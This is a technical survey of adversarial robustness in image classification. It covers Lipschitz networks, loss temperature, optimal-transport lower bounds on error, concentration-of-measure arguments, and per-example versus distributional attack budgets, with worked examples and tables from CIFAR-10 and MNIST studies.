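At K = 1, the network is right far more often than its predicted probabilities imply. Chiron and colleagues explain that a score with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change steeply enough to give confident predictions on both sides when the true class changes over a short distance. Even the best possible score then spreads probability too evenly across the classes.

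Some of the network's low confidence is easy to correct after training. Multiplying the finished network's scores by about 1.85 gave the best calibration, but it changed no labels, so accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. Training with K = 32 raised accuracy to 87 per cent. In this experiment, a small constant therefore reduced accuracy as well as confidence.

Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a temperature τ. When τ is low, the logistic loss is close to the straight line that serves as a lower bound in the theorem's proof. A classifier trained to minimise this loss will make many small errors if that gives larger margins elsewhere. Its accuracy may therefore be poor even though an accurate classifier satisfies the same constraint.

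On the 40 alternating points of Béthune and colleagues, with the constraint K = 1, whether the score with the lowest loss makes errors depends on τ. As τ approaches zero, that score labels only 22 of the 40 points correctly. At τ = 10, it labels all of them correctly, because any score that mislabels even one point has a higher average loss than the signed distance function. A single mislabeled point makes the average loss at least (log 2)/40, or 0.0173. The signed distance function gives every point a score of at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, so its average loss is at most log(1 + exp(−5)), or 0.0067.

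Béthune and colleagues blame the default of τ = 1 for part of the poor accuracy others reported for Lipschitz networks. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network that had 0.4 million parameters and used none of three common training aids (residual connections, batch normalisation and dropout). However, they fed this network pixel values between 0 and 256. A network that is 1-Lipschitz on that scale is 256-Lipschitz for pixels between 0 and 1, the scale used for the other CIFAR-10 radii and constants given here. The result shows that a network with a known Lipschitz constant can be highly accurate, but not that it can be so with a small constant on the usual scale.

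Their network that memorised random labels for CIFAR-100 did use pixels between 0 and 1, with τ = 256. It fitted nearly all the labels but certified only 38.2 per cent of the training images at a radius of 36/255 and 2.1 per cent at 72/255. *LipSSD* (2026) applies the same temperature to networks that locate objects in photographs, and describes the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

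Temperature also lets the learner counter a contraction. When the inputs in the small example are shrunk by a factor of 0.1, setting τ = 10 restores the original loss of 0.145. An adversary who knows that τ is 10 can respond by shrinking the inputs ten times further. Each side can counter any fixed choice by the other, so the loss depends on who chooses last. Accuracy in the small example stays at 100 per cent throughout.

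### Two experiments with transport adversaries

Cranko and colleagues tested their adversaries in what they call toy experiments, one on an artificial problem and one on real images. In each, they computed the attacked inputs first and then trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a linear score, on either clean or attacked data.

Each example in the artificial problem has a single input, x. Class +1 follows a bell curve centred on 0.2, and class −1 follows one centred on 0.6 that is twice as wide. The adversary replaces x with (1 − α)x + α·m, where m is the mean of all inputs, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 moves every input to m. The transport distance between the classes starts at about 0.4 and falls in proportion to 1 − α. In theory, the loss approaches that of the 50 per cent forecast as α approaches 1. In the experiment, training on clean data and testing on attacked data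 consistently gave the highest loss.

When α is below 1, a learner who adapts to this attack can label inputs as accurately as before. If the classes are equally common, m is 0.4 and a threshold near 0.35 labels about 97 per cent of the clean inputs correctly. The attack moves every input in a known way without changing their order, so moving the threshold to match keeps accuracy at about 97 per cent. At α = 0.9, the classes centre on 0.38 and 0.42, both above 0.35, so a classifier that keeps the old threshold mislabels nearly every input of class +1. The high loss of the classifier trained on clean data is therefore what one would expect from an outdated threshold, which retraining can correct.

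For the second experiment, Cranko and colleagues took 100 images each of the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from the USPS collection, at 8 by 8 pixels. The adversary could move each image by at most α in the 1-norm. Within that budget, it searched for changes that minimised a version of the transport distance that uses squared distances. The square root of this quantity is never smaller than the ordinary transport distance used in the theorem, so making it small makes that distance small too. The table gives the log loss for each pairing of training and test data, with the budget as a fraction of d, the 1-norm distance between the mean images of the two clean classes.

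| Training images | Test images | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.30 | Budget 0.45 | Budget 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Cranko and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. A 50 per cent forecast has a loss of 1 in base 2 and 0.693 in natural logarithms. In either base, the learner trained and tested on attacked images at the largest budget does about as badly as a 50 per cent forecast, or worse.

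The linear score helps to explain the steep rise between the last two budgets. For a linear score, the difference between the classes' mean scores depends only on their mean images. The adversary can move each mean by up to α, so a budget of 0.5d is enough in principle to make the two means coincide. The mean scores are then equal whatever the weights, so no linear score can have a lower loss than the 50 per cent forecast. The classes could still differ in ways that a non-linear Lipschitz network would detect, so the result for logistic regression does not carry over to such networks.

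It is also hard to tell from the table how many labels are wrong. At a budget of 0.30, the classifier trained on clean images mislabels at most 25 per cent of the attacked images if the logarithm has base 2, and at most 36 per cent if it is natural. It may mislabel far fewer. An average loss proves that there are errors only if it is higher than the loss of the 50 per cent forecast. The two highest values, 0.74 and 0.96, are higher if the logarithm is natural, but not if the base is 2. In the paper's sample images, 1s and 3s turn into plausible versions of each other as the budget grows, so errors are likely at the largest budgets, but we would need error rates to know how many there were.

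The samples are also small, and this seems to matter at budgets of 0.45 and 0.60, where training on attacked images gave a higher loss on attacked images than training on clean ones did. Logistic regression minimises the loss on its training images, so unless something limited the fit, training on attacked images could not give a higher loss on those same images than training on clean ones. The classifier most likely overfitted its few training images, in which case part of the 0.96 comes from the shortage of data and not the strength of the attack.

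Training against a weak adversary lowered the loss on clean images from 0.03 to 0.00 at the two smallest budgets and to 0.01 at the third. At the largest budget, the loss rose to 0.20. Cranko and colleagues interpret the improvement as better generalisation and note that others had observed the same effect, including with mixup. But the gain may be largely added confidence, because a loss of 0.03 means that the learner trained on clean images already labelled at least 95 per cent of them correctly. In the small example, a learner who fits the score 10x to inputs shrunk by a factor of 0.1 has a loss of about 0.000002 on clean data instead of 0.145, but assigns exactly the same labels.

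## Budgets at which every classifier fails

If an adversary can move an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 to the same point, every classifier, however it was trained, mislabels at least one of them, because it gives only one answer at that point. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used this observation in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* to derive the lowest error rate that any two-class classifier can reach under a per-example budget. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

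### The lowest possible error with two classes

An adversary with a budget of e per example can make two inputs identical if they are at most 2e apart, by moving both to their midpoint. Take n examples from each class, and say that two examples from opposite classes conflict if they are at most 2e apart.

1. Pick as many conflicting pairs as possible without using any example twice, and let M be their number. The adversary moves each pair to its midpoint, so every classifier makes at least M errors on the 2n examples.
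2. By a theorem of Dénes Kőnig on two-sided graphs, some set of M examples includes at least one member of every conflicting pair.
3. Set those M examples aside. The remaining examples of opposite class are all more than 2e apart. A classifier that answers +1 within e of a remaining example of class +1, and −1 everywhere else, gets all the remaining examples right under attack.

The lowest possible error rate is therefore exactly M/(2n), half the largest share of each class that the adversary can pair off. For two equally common classes with any distributions, the formula is

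lowest error = (1 − D)/2,

where D is the smallest share of pairs more than 2e apart in any coupling of the two classes. Like W1, D is a transport cost, but a pair now costs 1 if it is more than 2e apart and nothing otherwise. Pydi and Jog replace Kőnig's theorem with Strassen's theorem, which does the same job for continuous distributions.

In the small example, inputs of opposite class are at least 2 apart, so the lowest error is zero up to e = 1. At e = 1.5, the adversary can pair every x between 1 and 2 with x − 3, which lies between −2 and −1. This uses half of each class, so the lowest error is 25 per cent. For any e between 1 and 2, pairing x with x − 2e gives a lowest error of (e − 1)/2, which reaches 50 per cent at e = 2. (Pydi and Jog print a formula for uniform distributions that gives e − 1 here. It omits the factor of one half from their main theorem and would imply 100 per cent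 error at e = 2, although a constant answer is right half the time.)

The score f(x) = x has the lowest possible error at all these budgets, because the adversary can push an input to 0 only if |x| ≤ e, which holds for a share (e − 1)/2 of the inputs. Above e = 2, the score does worse than guessing. At e = 2.5, for example, the adversary can flip 75 per cent of its answers, while a constant classifier still gets half of them right.

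The Lipschitz constraint therefore adds no classification errors here. The same is true of every two-class problem with a Euclidean budget, because the signed distance to the best classifier's decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same labels as that classifier.

The order in which the adversary and the learner choose also makes no difference. Pydi and Jog prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2021) that, in Euclidean space, each side has a strategy it can announce in advance without doing any worse. At e = 1.5 in the small example, the adversary can announce that it will subtract 1.5 from the inputs between 1 and 2 and add 1.5 to those between −2 and −1. Both groups are then spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and a learner who knows this still gets half of the inputs wrong.

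The same paper extends the formula to unequal classes. If 90 per cent of inputs belong to class +1 in the small example, the lowest error at budget e is 0.1·(e − 1), or 5 per cent at e = 1.5. The lowest error never exceeds 10 per cent, because a classifier that always answers +1 is wrong only on the 10 per cent of inputs in the other class.

### When guessing is the best any classifier can do

With equally common classes, the lowest error is 50 per cent exactly when some coupling keeps all pairs within 2e of each other. Pydi and Jog write this condition as W∞ ≤ 2e. W∞ is a stricter relative of W1, defined as the smallest value that the longest distance between paired points can take across all couplings. In the small example, matching equal quantiles puts every pair 4 apart, so W∞ = 4 and the critical budget is 2.

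W∞ is very sensitive to outliers. If 1 per cent of class +1 were at x = 100, the critical budget would rise above 50, but a budget of 2 would still force an error of 49.5 per cent.

The ordinary transport distance gives only a weak bound. The share of pairs more than 2e apart is at most their average distance divided by 2e, so

lowest error ≥ ½ · (1 − W1/(2e)).

In the small example, this gives zero at e = 2, where the true value is 50 per cent, and only 25 per cent at e = 4. W1 determines how far an adversary can raise the loss of a Lipschitz score, but the number of wrong labels depends on how many pairs are within the adversary's reach.

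### Bell curves and faint features

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem for classes that follow bell curves with the same spread, as did Pydi and Jog. Suppose that the two means are m apart and each class has standard deviation σ in every direction. Under a Euclidean budget e below m/2,

lowest error = Q((m/2 − e)/σ),

where Q(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above t. With means at −2 and 2 and σ = 1, the lowest error is 2.3 per cent without an attack, 15.9 per cent at e = 1 and 50 per cent at e = 2. The best boundary lies halfway between the means for every budget up to that point.

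This changes when the adversary's norm does not match the spread of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an adversary with budget e in the maximum norm can erase every feature whose mean is smaller than e. Suppose the first number in each input has mean 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, another 300 have means 0.1 and −0.1, and all have standard deviation 1.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error at e = 0.1, maximum norm |
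|---|---|---|
| Weights every number by its mean | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| Uses the first number only | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The first classifier is the best possible without an attack, and the second is the best possible at this budget. No classifier is both, so accuracy and robustness conflict here. The faint numbers resemble the weakly varying directions where Prach and Lampert found much of the information that ordinary networks use on CIFAR-10.

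### Bounds for image collections

To apply the formula to images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, numbered 3 and 7, in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They calculated the distance between every two images of opposite class and used a standard matching algorithm to find the largest set of conflicting pairs. They then used the same data to attack networks they had trained on attacked images.

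The networks' error rates always exceeded the formula's lower bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Training failed to converge above a Euclidean budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 has the classes that are furthest apart, and its lower bound reaches 50 per cent only at a much larger budget than the other two. The networks' true error rates may be higher, since Bhagoji and colleagues tested them with only one kind of attack.

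Pydi and Jog repeated the calculation for classes 3 and 5. They used 5,000 images per class on every dataset except CIFAR-10, for which they don't give a number. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was zero at a Euclidean budget of 3 and at a maximum-norm budget of 40/255, which is about five times the usual attack size of 0.031.

These zeros are consistent with Huster and colleagues' finding that about 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images lie within 4.58 of an image from another class, because the matching uses each image only once. If one blurred picture is close to hundreds of others, a classifier can misclassify that picture and get all the others right.

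### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the best accuracy a classifier can achieve under attack depends on more than which pairs of examples the adversary can merge. Suppose three examples from different classes form an equilateral triangle with sides of length s. An adversary with budget e can merge any two of them if s ≤ 2e, but can bring all three to one point only if s ≤ √3·e, or about 1.73e. If s lies between these values, a classifier that answers at random can be right with probability ½ on each example, by splitting its answer evenly between the two classes whose examples can reach a given point. A classifier that always gives the same answer at a given point can guarantee a correct answer on only one of the three. If the adversary can bring all three together, no classifier can average better than one third.

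*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the lowest possible error with a linear program. The program assigns each example a probability that the classifier answers correctly whatever the adversary does. For every group of examples from different classes that the adversary can bring to one point, these probabilities can add up to at most 1. The lowest possible error is 1 minus the largest average probability that these constraints allow.

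The number of groups grows very quickly, so for all ten classes Dai and colleagues computed bounds using only pairs, triples and groups of four. Leaving out larger groups can only lower the result, so it is still a valid lower bound. At moderate budgets, the omission also seems to lower the bound only slightly. In their three-class tests, triples made a difference only once the lowest error exceeded 40 per cent. In the ten-class tests, a separate upper bound stayed close to the lower one up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

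They compared these bounds with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard at the time:

| Dataset | Euclidean budget | Lowest possible error | Error of the best certified network, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

More recent networks have not closed the gap. The largest LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues, from 2026, gives no correct certified answer for 44 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.42, where the bound is also zero. Part of the gap comes from generalisation, because the bounds are for training images and the networks are scored on new ones. But Dai and colleagues also found a large gap on training images. In a three-class problem from CIFAR-10, they trained a network on attacked images, and its error did not fall much below 60 per cent at a budget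 where the lowest possible error is near zero. Larger networks helped only slightly, and only at small budgets.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends such bounds from wrong labels to other losses, including cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. In the small example at e = 1.5, the adversary can make the two classes impossible to tell apart on half of all inputs but not on the rest, so an unconstrained learner can reduce its loss to half of log 2, or 0.347. Under the same budget, the lowest loss any 1-Lipschitz score can reach is 0.512, which f(x) = x achieves. The Lipschitz constraint therefore raises the loss in this example, although it causes no extra wrong labels.

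### What a finite sample can hide

A bound of zero for a set of images means that some classifier withstands the adversary on those images, but perhaps none does on new images from the same classes. Yang and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 training images at random. The lowest possible error on those images at the usual attack size is zero, but every classifier is wrong nine times out of ten on new images with random labels.

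Sampling also biases the bound downwards. The best classifier for a sample can fit accidental gaps in it, so the lowest error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest error on the full distribution. For example, with one randomly drawn input from each class of the small example and e = 1.5, the two inputs are close enough to merge with probability 1/8. The lowest error is therefore 6.25 per cent on average, while the true value is 25 per cent. Because of this bias, a high bound on a large sample is stronger evidence about the true value than a low one.

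Pydi and Jog consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier under very strong attacks, so they also calculated bounds for images with added noise. Each image becomes the centre of a bell curve, which fills the gaps between the examples. At the highest noise level they used, the standard deviation is half the mean distance between images of the two classes, and the lower bound for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3 rises from zero to 25 per cent.

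Much of that increase comes from the noise rather than the adversary. For two images at the mean distance, the bell-curve formula gives an error of Q(1), or about 16 per cent, at a budget of zero. Pydi and Jog describe the 25 per cent as a limit for any algorithm trained with such noise, but it applies only to errors on noisy images. A network trained on noisy images may still do better on the originals.

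Small changes in the data can also change the bound abruptly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes and a sequence of distributions that approach a limit. The lowest possible error is one third for every distribution in the sequence but two thirds for the limit. In the limit, the adversary's budget is just large enough to bring all three classes to one point, whereas in every earlier distribution the third class is slightly out of reach. An estimate from a sample could therefore be far from the true value if many examples lie almost exactly at the critical distance.

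### The argument from high dimensions

Other work tries to show, without measuring any data, that robustness is impossible. In many high-dimensional distributions, most points lie close to every region whose probability is not negligible, a property called concentration of measure. If it holds for images, most images lie close to any such region where the classifier gives a different answer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes results of this kind for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube.

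The cube is the natural case for images because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) proved a bound for the cube. The bound can be derived as follows.

1. Draw each of d numbers independently from a standard bell curve. By a classical theorem, if a region has a probability of at least ½, then at most a share Q(t) of all points lie further than t from it. The worst case is a region with a flat boundary through the centre, where only one direction matters, so d does not appear in the bound.
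2. Replace each number by the share of the bell curve that lies below it. The new numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, so the points fill the cube evenly. This replacement has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so distances shrink to at most 0.4 times their previous size.
3. Therefore at most a share Q(2.51·e) of the cube lies further than e from any region that fills at least half of it.

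If a classifier divides the cube into two equal halves, the points whose class an adversary with budget e cannot change make up at most 2·Q(2.51·e) of the cube. The same limit holds with more classes, provided none fills more than half the cube. At e = 1 the limit is 1.2 per cent, so an adversary can change the classifier's answer on at least 98.8 per cent of uniformly distributed inputs.

A fixed Euclidean budget becomes less visible as the number of dimensions, d, grows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes this as the mean squared change per value tending to zero. A budget of 1 allows a typical change of about 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about two thirds of a level in an ImageNet image.

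Other bounds start from the classifier's error rate without an attack. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied two classes on concentric spheres. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all points lie within about 0.042 of an error. To keep half of the points further than 0.1 from any error, the classifier would need an error rate below about two in a hundred million. Dohmatob (2019) extended such results to a broad family of distributions in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that these bounds depend on the error rate without an attack and become informative only above a critical budget. The pairing bound works at every budget and can be positive even if some classifier makes no errors without an attack.

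Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. Suppose the generator is L-Lipschitz and no class has a probability above ½. By the first step of the cube argument, at least 95 per cent of the random lists are within a distance of 2 from a list whose image the classifier labels differently. The two images are at most 2L apart. Since L is the Lipschitz constant of the generator, not the classifier, a small L helps the adversary by lowering the budget that suffices.

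### Whether real images concentrate in this way

The weak point of all these arguments is their assumption about the data. Two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions are each as concentrated as the theorems require. But if their means are 10σ apart, the lowest possible error under a budget of 3σ is Q(2), or about 2.3 per cent, regardless of the number of dimensions. A boundary through the nearly empty space between the classes gives an error rate of about three in ten million without an attack. Concentration means that a classifier needs such a low error rate to be robust, but it doesn't prevent a classifier from achieving one.

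Photographs do not fill the cube evenly. If they did, no classifier for ten equally common classes could classify more than 29 per cent of them correctly with a certified radius of 0.42, but the best LipNeXt network reaches 55.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 test images. The cube bound can cover uneven data if it is multiplied by the largest ratio of the data's density to that of an even spread. In 3,072 dimensions this ratio becomes very large. If every value merely avoided the top 0.2 per cent of its range, the ratio would be at least 469, and the bound for e = 1 would exceed 100 per cent and so rule out nothing.

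An uneven spread alone does not make images safe, because the classes must also have space between them. If photographs evenly filled a smaller cube and the classes divided that cube between them, the same argument would apply inside it with even smaller budgets. Fawzi and colleagues assume a continuous generator, which rules out space between classes because it cannot produce two separate groups of images without also producing images in the gap.

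*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice, because real data may have enough low-dimensional structure to avoid it. The measured distances between classes are consistent with this view but cannot confirm it, since even randomly labelled images are well separated in a finite sample. Certificates on new images are better evidence, because the network was not trained on those images. So far they cover a little over half of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42. It is still unknown whether any classifier could protect most images at a radius of 1 or 2.

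## A budget per example against a budget on average

An adversary who may move each input by at most 0.1 cannot flip any answer in the small example, because the closest inputs, 1 and −1, are 1 away from the boundary. If the limit of 0.1 applies only to the average movement, the adversary can leave most inputs alone and use the whole budget to move the closest ones, which flips about 9.2 per cent of the answers.

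### Spending the budget on the nearest inputs

The distance to the boundary is spread evenly between 1 and 3, so its density is ½. If the adversary moves every input closer than t to the boundary, the average movement over all inputs is

∫₁ᵗ (s/2) ds = (t² − 1)/4.

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives t = √1.4 ≈ 1.183. The share of inputs closer than that is (t − 1)/2 ≈ 0.092, and an arbitrarily small further step takes them across. For an average budget b up to 2, the share is (√(1 + 4b) − 1)/2.

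| Budget | Answers flipped, limit per example | Answers flipped, limit on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 61.8% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that the same greedy method is optimal for any classifier and any finite dataset. The adversary faces what they call a fractional knapsack problem. Each example has a price, its distance d to the nearest misclassified input, and the adversary buys the cheapest examples first. If the money runs out partway through an example, the adversary moves only part of that example's probability. A duality formula gives the same answer without any sorting:

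worst error = the minimum over t > 0 of [b·t + the average of max(0, 1 − t·d)].

In the small example with b = 0.1, the minimum is at t = 0.845. Only inputs with d below 1/t = 1.183 contribute to the average, and these are the inputs the adversary attacks.

With a budget on average, the adversary can flip a fraction ρ of the answers if ρ times the mean distance to the boundary, taken over the closest fraction ρ of inputs, is within the budget. Here the closest 9.2 per cent of inputs are 1.092 away on average, so flipping them takes an average budget of about 0.092 × 1.092 = 0.1. To withstand an average budget, a classifier therefore needs a large mean distance among the inputs closest to its boundary. For very small budgets and finite data, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the best classifier makes the fewest errors and, among those that do, keeps its closest correctly classified example furthest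 from the boundary. As the budget grows, more of the inputs count, until the criterion becomes the average distance over all of them.

### Lipschitz regularisation as distributional robustness

A Lipschitz constraint also gives a guarantee against average budgets, but for the loss. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko and colleagues consider every distribution within transport distance r of the data, with the labels fixed. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. Then

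worst expected loss ≤ clean loss + r·L.

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, an attack with an average budget of r raises the expected loss by at most rL, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input. For logistic loss and a K-Lipschitz score, L is at most K. Training to minimise the expected loss plus rK therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound also covers attacks with a per-example budget of r, because they all satisfy an average budget of r.

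Cranko and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal if the loss is a convex function of the input and the inputs fill an unbounded linear space, such as all lists of d numbers. A convex function with Lipschitz constant L has slopes arbitrarily close to L far out in some direction. The adversary can therefore move a tiny share of the inputs very far in that direction and raise the loss by almost L per unit of distance. In the small example with r = 0.1, it can move one input in a thousand by a distance of 100, across the boundary. This raises the loss of f(x) = x from 0.145 to 0.243, just below the limit of 0.245, but makes only 0.1 per cent of the labels wrong. Moving many more inputs a short distance, with the same average budget, makes 9.2 per cent of the labels wrong but raises the loss only to 0.182.

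Neural networks generally meet neither condition. Pixel values are bounded, so the adversary cannot move an image arbitrarily far. If the inputs in the small example must stay between −3 and 3, the worst loss at r = 0.1 is about 0.213. A network's loss is also rarely convex in its input. Cranko and colleagues bound the resulting slack by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that is nowhere above it. But if the loss is bounded over the whole space, its envelope is flat, and their bound on the slack is the full r·L. The inequality is still valid, but it may be loose. For instance, with the score capped at 1 and −1, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.073 on the increase in loss, while the true maximum is 0.049.

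Cranko and colleagues found the inequality fairly tight in a simulation. They drew 100 random Gaussian-kernel classifiers on MNIST digits and compared the loss under a per-example attack with the clean loss plus r times an estimated Lipschitz constant. The two values were close for nearly all the classifiers. These were random functions, not trained networks, so the result is only weak evidence of how tight the inequality is for deep learning.

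Cranko and colleagues also ask when an adversary who gives each input its own budget, averaging at most r, can raise the expected loss as much as the worst distribution within transport distance r. Their theorem requires that no single input have positive probability. Each example in a dataset does have positive probability, so equality can fail there, although they say that datasets qualify because every finite set is compact. Take a single example at x = 1 with the capped score and r = 0.1. Moving the whole example to 0.9 raises the loss by 0.028, whereas moving 5 per cent of its probability to −1 raises it by 0.05.

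### The budget at which the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is informative only while clean loss + r·K is below log 2, the loss of a 50 per cent forecast. It runs out at

r = (log 2 − clean loss)/K.

The theory that justifies the Lipschitz penalty also gives a finite budget beyond which the penalty guarantees nothing useful. For f(x) = x in the small example, this budget is 0.548. The classifier has not necessarily failed at that point. An adversary with that average budget who aims for wrong labels can flip 39 per cent of the labels.

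Choosing another K cannot raise this limit far. By the inequality behind the defeat theorem, the clean loss of any K-Lipschitz score is at least log 2 − K·W1/4 when the classes are equally common. The guarantee therefore runs out at or before r = W1/4, which is 1 in the small example. For the score Kx, the radius at which it runs out approaches 1 as K goes to zero. With K = 10 it runs out at 0.069, although the boundary and the distances to it are unchanged. To find how many labels an average budget can flip, it is better to use the distances or the certified radii than the loss.

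### When the adversary pays for distance

*On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution* (Carlier and Sylvestre, 2025) studies a game that replaces the adversary's fixed budget with a penalty. The adversary may move any input x to any point z, with penalty c(x, z). It tries to maximise the learner's loss minus the total penalty, and the learner tries to minimise the same quantity. A per-example budget is the special case where the penalty is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it.

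With a hard limit on each example, there may be no continuous score that minimizes the learner's loss. Suppose the adversary in the small example has a per-example budget of exactly 1 and the learner uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The adversary can move inputs of both classes up to 0. Under attack, the score Kx, capped at 1 and −1, has a loss of 1/(4K). Increasing K always lowers this loss, but only a score that jumps at 0 brings it to zero.

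Carlier and Sylvestre prove that the learner has a continuous optimal score under these conditions:

- The inputs form a compact set, such as the cube of possible images.
- The cost varies continuously with both the start and the end of the move.
- The loss is convex, never rises as the score moves towards the correct label, and grows without limit for ever more confident errors.

The two classes can have any distributions. If, for at least one class, the cost function is also Lipschitz and the loss is either the hinge loss or strictly monotone, then the learner has an optimal score that is Lipschitz. Logistic loss with a cost function proportional to distance meets all these conditions.

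The proof starts with the most that the adversary can gain by moving an input x, net of the cost of the move. The adversary can reach the same destinations from two nearby inputs at nearly the same cost, so this gain varies continuously with x. It determines how much loss the learner can tolerate at each destination z for each label. These two limits confine the score at z to an interval whose ends vary continuously with z, and any continuous score within these intervals is optimal. When the cost is Lipschitz and the loss has a Lipschitz inverse, at least one end of the interval is Lipschitz too. This last step fails for the squared hinge loss because its inverse is too steep near zero to be Lipschitz.

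Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty of 1 per unit of distance it moves an input in the small example. Against the fixed score f(x) = x, moving an input by s raises the logistic loss by at most s and incurs a penalty of s, so the adversary gains nothing. The score therefore guarantees the learner a loss of at most 0.145, though another score may do better. But if the adversary announced that it would leave the inputs alone, the learner could use arbitrarily large scores and bring its loss close to zero. Carlier and Sylvestre prove that, for strictly monotone losses, an optimal adversary mixes the classes wherever it places inputs, so the learner can never be certain of a label.

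A penalty per unit of distance is closely related to an average budget. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's duality formula, t is this penalty, and each wrong label is worth 1 to the adversary. The 2025 result is therefore a reason to prefer Lipschitz scores against adversaries that are heavily penalized for long moves, but not against adversaries with a hard limit on how far they can move each input.

### Distributional attacks on image classifiers

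Most experiments on images limit the root mean square of the movements, which penalises long moves more than limiting the plain average. In the small example, a root-mean-square budget of 0.1 flips about 1.0 per cent of the answers, compared with none under a per-example budget and 9.2 per cent under an average budget.

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist per-example attacks. For a small budget δ, they approximate the worst loss as the clean loss plus δ·Υ, where Υ is the root mean square of the loss's slope at the data. In the small example, Υ is 0.147, while the steepest slope anywhere, which determines the bound of Cranko and colleagues, is 1. The attack moves each image in proportion to the loss's slope at that image, then repeats the step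 and scales the movements back to the budget.

The table gives the networks' average accuracy. The per-example column uses AutoAttack, and the other columns use the new attack with three different losses.

| Norm and budget | Per example | Root mean square, cross-entropy | Root mean square, DLR | Root mean square, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
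| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.8% | 74.6% | 78.7% | 61.7% |

DLR is a loss based on the winning score's lead, divided by another gap between scores. ReDLR is the same loss, but set to zero for images the network already misclassifies. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy or DLR wastes much of its shared budget on these images, and can do less damage than a per-example attack. With ReDLR, it saves the budget for images that are still classified correctly.

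Robustness to one kind of budget poorly predicts robustness to the other. Two of the networks had almost the same accuracy, 66.6 and 66.1 per cent, under a per-example budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Their accuracy fell to 48.0 and 59.3 per cent under the root-mean-square budget of the same size.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025) later tried to train networks against this threat in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more passes through 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 images, attacked with ReDLR under a root-mean-square budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Each cell shows accuracy under attack before and after the extra training.

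| Original training data | Per example, 8/255 | Root mean square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 2019 network | 57.1 → 60.0% | 43.0 → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only, 2024 network | 60.1 → 62.1% | 43.8 → 53.4% |
| With external photographs | 66.4 → 63.4% | 51.0 → 52.1% |
| With 20 million synthetic images, network A | 70.9 → 68.7% | 53.2 → 58.0% |
| With 20 million synthetic images, network B | 70.6 → 69.2% | 52.1 → 55.9% |

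All five models improved against the distributional attack, but the three originally trained on extra data lost some of their per-example robustness. Accuracy without an attack fell by 1 to 3.6 points. The training and the test used the same kind of attack, so part of the gain may not extend to other kinds.

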